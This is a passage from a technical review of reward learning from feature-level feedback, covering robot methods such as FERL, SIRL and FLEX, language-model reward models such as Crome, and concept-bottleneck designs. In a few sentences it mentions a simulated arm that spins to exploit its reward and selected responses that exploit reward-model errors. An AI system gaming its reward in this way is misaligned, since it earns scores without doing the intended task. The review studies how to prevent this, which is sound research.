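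Hwang and colleagues also trained robots with the learned rewards, which matters because accuracy on pairs poorly predicted behaviour in the experiments of Tien and colleagues. In the cube tasks with swapped colours, rewards from ReCouPLe led to higher success rates than rewards from comparisons or the simple reason loss. The advantage was most noticeable in Pick and Pull, even though ReCouPLe's reward accuracy had been no better in Pull. On the unseen puck task, ReCouPLe improved performance by up to a factor of two. Across the puck tasks, reward accuracy after the shift correlated with the robots' success at 0.92.

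However, the robots learned from a fixed collection of recorded movements. This is an easier test than letting them search freely for high scores, because they have fewer opportunities to find an exploit like the spinning arm's, whatever kind of feedback shaped their reward.

### Scoring types of moments

Feature-level feedback can also be a general description, such as "situations like this are good". *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl et al., 2025) compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments, including running robots, a robot arm and motorway driving. Ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections concerned particular behaviour. The other two kinds were descriptions and comparisons between descriptions.

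A program made the descriptions by sorting recorded moments into 10,000 clusters of similar states and actions. It averaged the moments in each cluster and scored the average based on those moments' true rewards. The program also produced the other kinds of feedback, so none of the feedback came from people.

Robots trained on descriptions, or on comparisons between descriptions, generally performed best, although demonstrations worked better for a simulated swimmer. Descriptions also still worked well when the researchers added errors to the feedback. For a simulated running robot, for example, errors harmed the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons more than those learned from descriptions.

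But these descriptions are very different from saying that size matters and colour doesn't. Each one is a score for an averaged moment with all its features included, and doesn't show which feature earned the score. It is also much more precise than a comparison of two clips of up to 50 steps each, because the learner doesn't have to work out which steps were good. This precision may explain much of the advantage. Comparisons between descriptions also did well, though each conveys at most about as much information as an ordinary comparison, which suggests that judging single moments is more important than having numerical scores.

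When Metz and colleagues reduced the amount of feedback, comparisons of clips did relatively well, but descriptions did noticeably worse than before. They caution that the test may have put descriptions at a disadvantage, because they sampled the existing fine clusters instead of making fewer, coarser ones.

The study tested more than familiar pairs, because the trained robots visited situations that differed from the recorded data. But it did not reverse any correlation from training, and the researchers expected the learned rewards to be unreliable for behaviour far from the recordings. The study is therefore clearer evidence for detailed feedback than for naming the right feature.

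### Language models that name what matters

With text, a language model can name the features. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* introduces Crome, a method in which Google's language model Gemini 2.0 Flash picks five attributes that determine the quality of an answer, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time. The reward model trains on about 60,000 original preference pairs and on new pairs in which the version with the better attribute is labelled as preferred.

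These rewrites can also change other properties, such as length, so Crome adds ties. Each tie pairs two answers to one question with an unrelated question, so that both answers are equally useless. For example, two answers about treating a burn might appear under a question about French history. The reward model should score them equally, however much they differ in length, tone or formatting. Unlike the ties in the hotel experiment, these don't require anyone to list the spurious features.

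The researchers compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds pairs made from answers to other questions but doesn't name any attributes. RRM and Crome used similar amounts of training data. The figures below are for reward models that read both answers together:

| Training method | Held-out pairs from the training source | RewardBench | RewardBench after rewording |
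|---|---|---|---|
| Original preferences | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |

RewardBench is a standard test of reward models. The changes in the last column mostly preserve the meaning of the answers. They include typos, paraphrases and, in one case, the comment "bad" added after every line of the better program.

On familiar pairs, Crome did slightly worse than ordinary training. Someone who looked only at those would have missed an improvement of almost 13 percentage points on reworded answers. About five of those points were available from RRM, without any information about attributes. When the reward model scored each answer separately, the pattern was similar, with 61.5% for ordinary training, 65.7% for RRM and 69.8% for Crome on the reworded test. (Crome didn't win everywhere. In this version it scored 65.8% on RewardBench's difficult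 chat questions, compared with 69.2% for RRM.)

Like ReCouPLe, Crome also needs to control what the reward model ignores. Every version with ties or similar neutral pairs did better than one with only attribute pairs. Training the reward model to reward accuracy did not stop it from also rewarding other things.

Crome's lead over RRM depended partly on the quality of the language model that supplied the attributes. When the researchers replaced Gemini with the smaller Gemma-3-27B, Crome scored 67.9% on the reworded test, and its lead shrank from about eight points to about three. They interpret the remaining lead as a sign that the method doesn't depend on a strong language model. But the drop suggests that much of the gain came from Gemini's knowledge of what makes a good answer, or from its skill at rewriting. No person stated a reason in these experiments, so the results don't show how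 well people's own reasons would have worked.

### Reasons written by people

Annotators for some preference datasets write down why they prefer an answer. Researchers can use these reasons to train a generative reward model, a language model that writes an explanation before giving its verdict. *Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained three reward models from the same language model, using 6,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human preferences and explanations. One learned only to score answers, the second learned to write explanations like the annotators', and the third learned from explanations written by QwQ-32B, another language model.

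| Test | Preferences only | With people's reasons | With a language model's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (familiar) | 75.6% | 81.0% | 76.1% |
| HelpSteer3 (moderate shift) | 71.9% | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| RewardBench | 78.1% | 80.8% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.5% |

HelpSteer3 has similar sources to HelpSteer2 but more varied and difficult examples. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can detect small errors and score answers without being biased by style. People's reasons gave a clear advantage on familiar data, but it disappeared under the moderate shift to HelpSteer3 and on RM-Bench. The reasons may have helped the model predict the HelpSteer2 annotators' judgments without teaching it much about answers in general.

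The result varied between versions. When the models had to predict how strongly people preferred an answer, the one with people's reasons did better than the one without after the moderate shift (71.4% against 68.8%) and on RM-Bench (68.9% against 66.3%). The comparison with the first column also mixes two changes, because only the models with reasons could write out an analysis before deciding. Comparing the second and third columns is cleaner, and it shows a benefit from human reasons on HelpSteer2 but none on HelpSteer3 in either version.

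Hong and colleagues got their best results on shifted data by training a model on long analyses by QwQ-32B and then rewarding it for correct verdicts, without using people's reasons for their choices. The model scored 73.3% on HelpSteer3 and 75.1% on RM-Bench. More thorough reasoning may therefore help a model with new cases even if it hasn't been told why people chose as they did.

A model's explanation can also be wrong when its verdict is right, which *R-Align* (2026) calls "spurious correctness". *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. An expert preferred the second of two responses, mainly because the first left out the product's name and exceeded the length limit. The language model o3-mini also chose the second response, but identified none of the expert's four reasons.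 It praised the response's emojis and, without checking the length, its claim to be under 100 characters. The larger model o3 also chose the second response and identified three of the four reasons.

To train a reward model on such reasons, the researchers had GPT-5 split experts' explanations from HelpSteer3 into separate points. Another language model checked which of these points appeared in the reward model's explanation. The training reward was

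$$R = R_{\text{reason}} \times R_{\text{verdict}}$$

where $R_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{reason}}$ is higher when the explanation contains more of the expert's points and lists them early. A correct verdict with none of the right reasons therefore earns nothing.

This raised accuracy over training on verdicts alone by about three percentage points on RM-Bench, to 87.1%, and by about seven on JudgeBench, another difficult benchmark, to 82.0%. The model also recovered 37% of experts' reasons, up from 25%. This comparison is fairer than the one between scoring and generative models, because the two models here both wrote explanations and differed only in their training reward.

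Even so, Wang and colleagues rewarded the model for what it wrote, and a model can write a good reason without using it to reach the verdict. ReCouPLe avoids this problem by computing the reward from the part that matches the reason and limiting the rest. Wang and colleagues' product of two rewards also gives more detailed guidance than right or wrong alone, so their model may simply have learned more from each example. The gain was also smaller on RM-Bench, which is designed to test resistance to style, than on JudgeBench, so it is hard to attribute most of the improvement to removing shortcuts.

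## Can people teach a feature the learner does not yet have?

Suppose a household robot is carrying coffee over its owner's laptop, and its reward is a weighted sum of two features, the cup's tilt and the cup's height above the table. If the owner says "keep away from the laptop", the robot has no weight it could change in response. It has the coordinates of its joints and of the laptop, but it lacks a function that turns them into a measure of closeness.

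Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, had people teach this function by moving the robot's arm. Their method, FERL, first learns the missing feature, then its weight. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, extended it to robots that start with no features.

### Noticing that a feature is missing

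FERL starts when the owner pushes the arm during a task. The robot works out how the push changes its known features, then calculates the most efficient push that would have had the same effect. Its confidence that the known features explain the push is

$$\hat\beta \propto \frac{1}{\lVert a \rVert^2 - \lVert a^* \rVert^2}$$

where $a$ is the owner's push and $a^*$ the efficient one. Suppose the owner pushes sideways, away from the laptop, with a strength of 5. Tilt and height stay the same, so the most efficient push with that effect is no push at all, and the confidence is 1/25, or 0.04 (taking the constant of proportionality as 1). If the owner had pushed straight down with a strength of 5, and 4.9 would have been enough, the confidence would be about 1.

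When the confidence is below a threshold (0.1 in the experiments), the robot pauses and asks the owner to teach it a new feature. A clumsy push can also lower the confidence, so the robot might ask about a feature it already has.

### Turning a movement into ordered pairs

The owner teaches the feature with traces:

1. The owner places the robot's hand above the laptop, where closeness is at its highest.
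2. The owner moves the hand away until the distance seems comfortable. Closeness should fall all the way.
3. The owner repeats this in other directions and from other heights.

Each position on a trace should have a higher feature value than every later one, so a trace with $n$ positions gives $n(n-1)/2$ ordered pairs. Traces in the 2022 experiments averaged 31 positions. A trace of that length gives 465 pairs, and ten give 4,650, while an ordinary comparison gives one. (The 2021 paper reports an average of 39 positions, which would give 741 pairs per trace.) However, the 465 pairs aren't independent evidence, because the 30 pairs of neighbouring positions imply the other 435.

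A small neural network learns the feature from these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, using the feature's value in place of the reward. These pairs only compare positions on the same trace, so the network could satisfy them all and still score one side of the laptop far higher than the other. A second penalty pushes all starting points towards one value and all end points towards another. Ten traces give only 90 pairs for this penalty, so the researchers use each pair five times and multiply the penalty by ten.

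### Learning the weight

The new feature enters the reward with a weight of zero. The robot then returns to the push it couldn't explain, and estimates how that push would have bent the rest of its planned path. If higher rewards are better, the update is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\text{bent path}) - \Phi(\text{planned path})\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the feature's total along a path and $\alpha$ sets the step size. If the push lowers total closeness from 8 to 3 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the weight goes from 0 to −0.5. The traces taught the robot to measure closeness, and the push shows that the owner wants less of it.

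### Six features and 10,000 test positions

In a study by Bobu and colleagues, an expert taught six features to a robot arm with seven joints: height above the table, the tilt of a cup, closeness to a laptop, closeness to a laptop in a new place, closeness to a person (which matters more in front of them than beside them), and closeness to either of two objects or the gap between them. The study tested each learned feature on 10,000 positions from across the arm's reach, many far from any trace. Four traces were enough for the table and the laptop. With ten traces, the network learned only the general shape of the two-object feature.

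Moving the laptop to a new place is the clearest test of a changed situation. The expert had varied the laptop's position during training, but results also depended on which measurements the network received. The researchers gave it either positions or orientations, depending on the feature. When it received both, it learned spurious correlations between them, and the features for the moved laptop and the person became much less accurate. An automatic procedure for choosing the inputs was right about 85% of the time.

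Twelve non-experts then taught three of the features in a simulator, giving ten traces for each. The errors in their features were much closer to the expert's than to an untrained network's, and the difference from the expert was not statistically significant (p = 0.096). But all twelve had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach, whereas an owner who only knows that they dislike the robot's behaviour would have to work out the feature themselves.

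### Does teaching features improve the reward?

The researchers compared FERL with deep inverse reinforcement learning, in which a neural network infers a reward from demonstrations of the whole task. In the first set of experiments, the robot already had two features, one of them irrelevant, and lacked a third. FERL received up to ten traces of the missing feature, plus corrections. Deep inverse reinforcement learning received the known features and up to ten demonstrations, which were about twice as long as the traces.

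In the second set, the reward depended on one, two or three features, and the robot started with none. FERL received up to ten traces per feature and a total of one, two or three demonstrations. The baseline received up to 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations.

Reward error in the table is the average squared difference from the true reward over the 10,000 positions. Behaviour is the true reward earned by the robot's planned paths between 100 pairs of start and goal positions. The F statistic measures how clearly the methods differ relative to the noise, not how large the difference is.

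| What people taught | Who gave the traces | Reward error | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missing feature | Expert | FERL lower (F = 335.5, p < 0.0001) | FERL better (F = 15.0, p = 0.0001) |
| One missing feature | Novices | FERL lower (F = 41.2, p < 0.0001) | Not reported |
| Every feature | Expert | FERL lower (F = 148.8, p < 0.0001) | No significant difference |
| Every feature | Novices | No significant difference | Not reported |

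When the expert taught every feature, the two methods behaved equally well on the simplest task, where only height mattered. The researchers then left that task out and found that FERL did better on the other two (F = 5.7). They report p = 0.0097, although that F value would normally correspond to about 0.017.

The novices' features were good enough to help when the robot lacked only one feature, but their errors seem to have cancelled the advantage when the whole reward depended on them. The comparison put FERL at a disadvantage, because the novices had to drag a three-dimensional arm with a mouse while the baseline learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real robot. But an expert also supplied the corrections and demonstrations that set the weights on the novices' features, so nobody tested whether a novice could teach a complete reward.

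The baseline also learned from demonstrations rather than comparisons. Demonstrations show nearly ideal behaviour, so they seldom include positions where the robot's hand is above the laptop, whereas every laptop trace starts there. Bobu and colleagues give this as one reason why traces help. But people could also show the robot bad positions by comparing a path over the laptop with a path around it. The FERL experiments therefore leave open whether teaching features works better than asking for well-chosen comparisons.

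*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) did use baselines that learned from comparisons. The robot already has basic features, such as its distance to a stove, but has to learn when they matter, since that distance is unimportant when the stove is off. To teach it this, people compare two situations and say in which one the robot better respects the stove distance, or that there is no difference. The baselines instead learned their features from ordinary questions about which situation a person prefers.

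With simulated users, the feature questions reduced the number of preference comparisons needed to learn a new reward by a factor of ten. With only five to ten comparisons, accuracy was up to 15% better. This is good evidence for sample efficiency and for transfer to new rewards, but the experiments did not test distribution shift, because the test situations came from the same pool as the training situations. The experiments also started with the right basic features, which the robot with the coffee lacks.

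### When a trace has two explanations

Traces can be as ambiguous as comparisons of large red boxes with small blue ones. If a cup stands next to the laptop, an owner who moves the robot's hand away from the laptop also moves it away from the cup. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) tested this case with four models, including FERL's. None learned from the arm's traces that only the laptop mattered.

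The proposed solution is to replay the same robot movement while the person moves the laptop away in a virtual scene. The cup stays where it is, so the drop in the feature's value can only come from moving the laptop. This is similar to swapping the colours of the boxes, but the person changes the scene instead of choosing between two outcomes.

With these traces, one model, which was given measurements of the hand's position relative to each object, learned a nearly correct feature. Two models without those measurements marked too wide an area as dangerous, and FERL's network still couldn't link the feature to the laptop. The researchers made all the traces themselves, so it isn't clear whether other people would think to move the right object.

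### Asking what is similar

Some features are difficult to teach with a trace. An owner might care about "comfort" without knowing where it is highest or how to make it fall steadily. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem by showing people three trajectories and asking which two are most similar, so the owner doesn't have to name or isolate a feature. Two paths that stay low and keep clear of the laptop may seem alike to an owner who cares about those things, even if the arm moves differently in each.

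A network turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers. If the owner groups A with P and leaves out N, the penalty is

$$L = \max\big(d(A,P) - d(A,N) + \alpha,\; 0\big)$$

where $d$ is the squared distance between two lists and $\alpha$ is a margin. With $\alpha = 1$, $d(A,P) = 4$ and $d(A,N) = 2$, the penalty is 3. Training reduces it by moving A and P closer together and N further away, until $d(A,N)$ exceeds $d(A,P)$ by at least 1. A second term does the same from P's side. The robot then learns each user's reward from ordinary comparisons, with these numbers as its features.

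In simulation, the researchers compared SIRL with networks that had learned their features from an equal number of ordinary preference comparisons. They used each network to learn 20 new rewards. After 1,000 similarity questions, SIRL predicted preferences more accurately than any alternative, both in a small grid world and for a robot arm. After 100 questions, it had no advantage for the robot arm.

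The networks trained on preferences often did worse than a network with random, untrained features. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the preference-trained networks had learned features that merely correlated with what the simulated users wanted, and that such a bias is worse than starting with random features. If so, a network trained on comparisons can fit one reward well and still learn features that are poorly suited to learning the next one.

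The results with real people were more modest. Ten participants each answered 100 similarity questions and 100 preference questions about paths that differed in height and distance from a laptop. SIRL's features were about twice as good as random ones at predicting the two true features. They also improved the learned rewards, even for a participant whose similarity answers the researchers had left out (p = 0.043). But random features were the only baseline, and the researchers had told the participants which two features to consider.

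Some participants also found it hard to weigh the two features against each other. If path A matches B in height and C in distance from the laptop, the answer depends on which feature the person cares about more. Similarity questions may therefore capture some of the preferences they are meant to exclude.

### Features written by a language model

A language model can often infer the missing feature and write the code to measure it. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces ALGAE, a method that gives GPT-4o a person's demonstration and the best trajectory the robot can find under its current reward. GPT-4o proposes one feature that explains the difference and writes a function that computes it from the coordinates. The robot then relearns its reward weights from the demonstrations, and the process repeats if its behaviour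 still doesn't match them.

The table shows results on a simulated robot arm after the relevant object had moved. A score of 1 means the best possible path under the true reward, and 0 means the worst.

| Missing feature | ALGAE | Language model writes features and weights | Language model lists all features at once | Reward from raw coordinates | Random path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to laptop | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
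| Height above table | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Tilt of the hand | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Distance to person | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

The rewards learned from raw coordinates were nearly useless once objects had moved. A network given raw coordinates can fit the demonstrations by avoiding one spot on the table, whereas a feature defined as the distance to the laptop still applies when the laptop moves. ALGAE had a large advantage for the laptop but none for the person. The researchers also used the true features to decide when ALGAE had finished, which a robot in someone's home couldn't do.

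FLEX, the method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), uses spoken or written feedback to identify which feature mattered, information that ALGAE does not receive. If the owner says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", GPT-4o first checks whether the existing features cover the complaint. If they don't, it adds distance to the laptop as a feature. It can then widen this to distance from any electronic device, and remove features that now seem irrelevant, such as distance to a wooden bowl.

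In grid-world tests that required all three kinds of edit, FLEX scored 0.99 and ALGAE 0.69. GPT-4o scored 0.78 when asked to rewrite the whole feature list in one step. FLEX's large lead is not surprising, because the researchers designed the tests around the three edits. A second test is more informative. It used a series of five corrections on a simulated arm, with the objects changing in between. FLEX usually learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept performing well on earlier and later stages, while the alternatives got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features.

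Twelve people typed their own corrections and rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE at understanding their intent (p = 0.006). The researchers had told them what the robot was supposed to do, as in the FERL study.

Widening a feature is also risky because it goes beyond what the owner said. An owner who wants the coffee kept away from the laptop may not mind the robot carrying it over an old calculator. The researchers acknowledge that the language model's common sense works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. FLEX also ignores what a correction implies about a feature's weight, so it gives "stay even further away from the laptop" no more weight than "stay away".

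Sometimes an instruction doesn't identify a feature. *Masked IRL* (2025) gives the example of "stay away", which could refer to the laptop, the table or a person. Its method uses a language model to combine instructions with demonstrations, and needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than earlier language-based methods.

### If the feature stays missing

A robot that doesn't detect that it lacks a feature will attribute the owner's push to the features it already has. If the sideways push also lifts the hand a little, the robot may infer that the owner wants cups carried higher, and carry the next one higher but still over the laptop. A robot that detects the missing feature but can't learn it has only poor options. Bobu and colleagues write that earlier systems could either ignore the correction or stop the task.

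A correct reason doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a learner can measure the colour of a box but not its size, and has therefore learned to prefer red. If the annotator explains that size was the reason, the learner has no weight for size to adjust. It can only add colour-swapped pairs, which bring the colour weight to zero and every prediction to 50%. The learner is no longer confidently wrong, but it can't do better than chance until it can measure size.

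Asking more questions won't help a learner acquire a new feature if every question is about a feature on a fixed list. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot looks for features that vary widely across a person's demonstrations, such as the distance to a laptop. It tells the person it is uncertain about these features and asks for demonstrations that take them into account. The new demonstrations can distinguish a feature the person doesn't care about from one they neglected to demonstrate, but only if the feature is already among the robot's candidates.

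Adding a badly taught feature can also make the reward worse. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could check whether a new feature explains the owner's correction, or show the owner the behaviour it leads to and let them reject it. They leave both ideas to future work.

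## Do reward models built on named concepts generalise better?

Once a learner can measure features that people can name, a designer can build the whole reward from them. A concept bottleneck model does this by scoring a list of named concepts and computing the reward from those scores alone. If jargon and flattery aren't on the list, the model shouldn't be able to reward them.

### From concept scores to a reward

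Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, split the reward between two networks. An encoder reads the prompt $x$ and the response $y$ and gives each concept a score $c_k$. A second network reads only the prompt and gives each concept a weight $w_k$. The reward is the weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = w_1(x)\,c_1(x,y) + \dots + w_K(x)\,c_K(x,y)$$

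Suppose two answers explain how paracetamol works. Answer A is precise and long, while answer B is simpler, shorter and slightly less accurate. One user is revising for a pharmacology exam, and another wants an explanation for a seven-year-old.

| | Correctness | Readability | Verbosity | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of answer A | 2 | 1 | 2 | | |
| Scores of answer B | 1 | 2 | 1 | | |
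| Weights for the exam prompt | 3 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| Weights for the child's prompt | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 4 |

By the Bradley-Terry formula, the student has an 88% chance of preferring answer A, and the parent a 12% chance. With these scores, no fixed set of weights could rank the answers both ways. (The encoder also reads the prompt, so in practice the concept scores could differ between the two requests as well.)

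But the network that sets the weights can also learn shortcuts. If the medical prompts in the training data happened to have long preferred answers, it could learn to reward verbosity whenever a prompt mentions a drug. Naming the concepts doesn't prevent this, because verbosity is one of them and may legitimately matter for other prompts.

### Better concept scores, similar preference accuracy

Laguna and colleagues tested the design on UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 prompts with four responses each. GPT-4o compared pairs of responses on ten concepts, including helpfulness, correctness, verbosity, honesty and safety. The researchers then used a weighted sum of GPT-4o's ten verdicts to determine which response was "preferred", rather than asking people to choose.

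Labelling all ten concepts for every pair would take a lot of work, so the learner chose which concept to ask about in which pair. The best rule was expected information gain, which Bıyık and colleagues had used to choose pairs of trajectories. It improved concept accuracy (the share of concept comparisons the model predicts correctly) faster than choosing at random. Requesting the labels with the highest predicted variance made no significant difference. An answer can be hard to predict without being informative, as when the two trajectories are identical.

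Preference accuracy was about the same under every rule. This is surprising because the preference labels were calculated from the concept labels, so a model that predicted the concepts more accurately should also have predicted preferences more accurately. Perhaps the ten concepts usually rise and fall together, so a rough estimate of overall quality predicts the preference about as well as ten separate scores. Or the concept scores may have contained information about the preference that was unrelated to the concepts they were named after.

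The experiment shows that a learner can acquire interpretable concept scores from fewer labels. Because the test pairs also came from UltraFeedback, it doesn't show that the resulting reward transfers better to new situations.

Even the saving in labels depended on the encoder. The main results used Llama 2 7B, which was released before UltraFeedback. With the newer Llama-3-8B, extra concept labels brought little or no improvement. Laguna and colleagues suspect that this model was trained on UltraFeedback, because its internal representations already correlated strongly with the concepts. But a stronger model might represent helpfulness or readability well without that training, in which case concept labels will matter less as encoders improve.

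### Searching for high scores

In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) come closest to testing named concepts under distribution shift. They had a language model rate each response from 1 to 10 on 13 properties, such as factuality, readability and level of detail. They added length as a fourteenth feature, then used a set of comparisons to fit one fixed weight for each feature.

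An existing "gold" reward model for each dataset made the choices, so the true preferences were known, and new reward models were trained on those choices. Each new model then scored up to 256 responses to a prompt, and the highest-scoring one was selected. With more candidates, the selected response is more likely to be an unusual one that exploits an error in the reward, as the simulated Reacher arm did when it learned to spin. If the new reward is sound, the gold score of the selected responses should keep rising along with the new model's score. The rank correlation below measures how consistently the two scores rise together, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

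The win rate comes from a separate test that used the datasets' original preferences. It measures how often another language model, Claude 2, preferred the response the reward model picked out of 16 over a random one.

| Reward model | Rank correlation, assistant dialogues | Rank correlation, Reddit | Win rate, assistant dialogues | Win rate, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named features rated by GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
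| Named features rated by Flan-T5 | 0.926 | 0.928 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Ordinary reward model built on Flan-T5 | 0.665 | 0.057 | 58.8% | 56.4% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because both use the same small language model. The GPT-3.5 version chose from at most 16 responses, so the first test put less optimisation pressure on it. On Reddit, as the number of candidates grew, the ordinary reward model's scores had almost no relation to the gold scores, while the scores based on named features still tracked them well.

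However, most of the gain in win rate didn't require a list of features. On the assistant dialogues, a reward based only on Flan-T5's "helpfulness" rating won 70.7% of the time. This achieved about three quarters of the full feature set's improvement over the ordinary reward model. The other features together added only 3.5 percentage points, about one standard error. Asking whether an answer is helpful is nearly the same as asking whether it is good, so the main benefit may have come from using a language model's existing judgement instead of training a new model on limited data.

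More data also helped ordinary reward models. Two models trained on larger and more varied collections of comparisons beat Flan-T5's named features, one winning 82.9% of the time on the assistant dialogues and the other 61.9% on Reddit.

*Dataset Featurization* (2025) describes a method that finds features automatically. These features performed about as well as the same number of features hand-picked by Go and colleagues, and using more automatic features gave better results.

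Go and colleagues also trained pairs of reward models on separate halves of the data. The two named-feature models agreed closely once each had about 500 comparisons, while ordinary reward models often diverged. The named-feature models have only 14 weights to fit, which leaves little room for chance differences. But both got their ratings from the same language model, so they would share any mistakes in those ratings.

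### Features learned from comparisons

Comparisons alone can also produce features that transfer to new people. Barreto and colleagues trained a network on many raters' choices, then adapted the reward to a new user by freezing the learned features and fitting only that user's weights, which takes few comparisons.

Most of the raters were synthetic. Each one liked or disliked 13 properties of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs, but the network was given only the raters' choices. After ten comparisons from a new user, the model predicted that user's other choices correctly about 70% of the time. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model did not improve it. That model had learned its features from everyone's pooled choices, which seems to have removed the differences between people. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten comparisons in their prompts, did no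 better than chance.

In another test, the model chose among responses from language models that had not produced its training data. Its choices for new users were still better than an ordinary reward model's, and the advantage grew with the number of candidates. This is some evidence that the model generalises to new language models' responses as well as to new users, though the users' preferences still depended on the same 13 properties.

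Barreto and colleagues then used existing reward models as stand-ins for groups of real people. After adapting their method to each model with 50 comparisons, they tested it on preferences from that model that had not been used in training. Their method matched or significantly beat the alternatives in most cases. However, they had removed examples on which nearly all the reward models agreed, so the test favoured a method designed for disagreement.

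Their theory also implies that, with a fixed number of raters, some error about the wider population remains however many comparisons each rater makes. For a fixed number of comparisons, the error bound is therefore lowest when each one comes from a newly sampled rater.

### Features found inside a language model

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a reward as a weighted sum of such features. They learned the weights from ordinary preference comparisons and used GPT-4o to name the features afterwards.

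Their largest model scored 73.6 on the standard benchmark RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B, a larger ordinary reward model. Their model did much better on items with several equally good answers, but slightly worse on factuality and safety. The benchmark doesn't reverse any particular correlation in the training data, so the higher score isn't direct evidence that the features resist shortcuts.

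A model like this lets a designer apply feature-level feedback directly, by changing a feature's weight. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety feature, rewards rose for the preferred answers to safety questions and hardly changed elsewhere.

Even a feature that can be detected equally accurately in every setting may need a different weight in each. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to find features that explain people's choices in several datasets. Reddit users liked informality and jokes, while the annotators of two other datasets disliked them. A reward model that learned its weight for jokes from Reddit would wrongly reward them in the other two datasets, even if it detected jokes perfectly in all three. Prompt-dependent weights would solve this only if the audience could be identified from the prompt. On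 another dataset, Movva and colleagues predicted preferences better by fitting separate weights for individual annotators.

### Moving a list of concepts to another dataset

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether a list of concepts from one dataset could be useful on another. They modelled how annotators judge whether a single chatbot response is unsafe, rather than how they compare responses.

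GPT-4o listed the safety-related words and phrases in BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and the researchers condensed them into 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". An automatic procedure marked each concept as present or absent in every response. The researchers then fitted a simple model to each annotator's labels. They let a concept's presence count only towards "unsafe", which prevented implausible rules such as "a response is safe if it mentions food".

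They then used the same 483 concepts on a second dataset, WildGuardMix. The table shows results for models made of rules such as "unsafe if it contains A and B, or C".

| Whose labels the model predicts | Accuracy, BeaverTails | Unsafe responses caught, BeaverTails | Accuracy, WildGuardMix | Unsafe responses caught, WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 75% | 77% | 62% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 78% | 76% | 56% |
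| Qwen3-8B | 80% | 72% | 77% | 55% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73% | 47% | 80% | 54% |
| Qwen2-7B | 71% | 53% | 79% | 48% |
| Original dataset labels | 91% | 88% | 77% | 62% |

Oesterling and colleagues call the loss in performance minimal, which is reasonable for the accuracy with language-model annotators, two of which became easier to predict. But the models caught a smaller share of unsafe responses for every set of labels except Qwen3-4B's, and for the original labels the share fell from 88% to 62%. Some of this drop may reflect a harder test, since the BeaverTails results cover only responses about drugs, weapons and banned substances.

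The researchers also appear to have fitted new rules to the WildGuardMix labels. If so, the list of concepts and the method for detecting them carried over, but the judgement about which concepts make a response unsafe did not.

They made a new list of concepts for a third dataset, DICES, in which people had judged whether a chatbot's replies to provocative users were safe. In this dataset, a harmful question from the user didn't make the chatbot's reply unsafe, so the list needed concepts such as "model: asks a follow-up question". They needed a language model to detect these concepts, whereas they had used text similarity for the earlier lists.

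In another test, which went beyond held-out accuracy, GPT-4o edited unsafe responses to remove the concepts that led a fitted model to classify them as unsafe. The original language-model annotator then judged the edited responses. Its verdicts matched the fitted model's on most of them, which suggests that many of the concepts did influence the annotator. However, some edits only added a disclaimer, so a changed verdict does not always show that the targeted concept was removed.

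### Concept detectors can learn shortcuts too

A bottleneck moves the generalisation problem from the weights to the concept detectors. Suppose a designer wants a reward based only on size, and trains a size detector by asking annotators which of two boxes is larger. If every pair again shows a large red box and a small blue one, the annotators' answers are identical to the earlier preferences, so the detector can learn the same faulty weights as the reward did. The new reward would then still score a small red box above a large blue one, even though its only input is called "size".

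Each concept label in Laguna and colleagues' experiment records which of two responses is more readable, honest or safe. The label is a judgement about a feature, but the learner receives it as a comparison of instances. If the more readable response is usually shorter, the readability detector can learn brevity instead.

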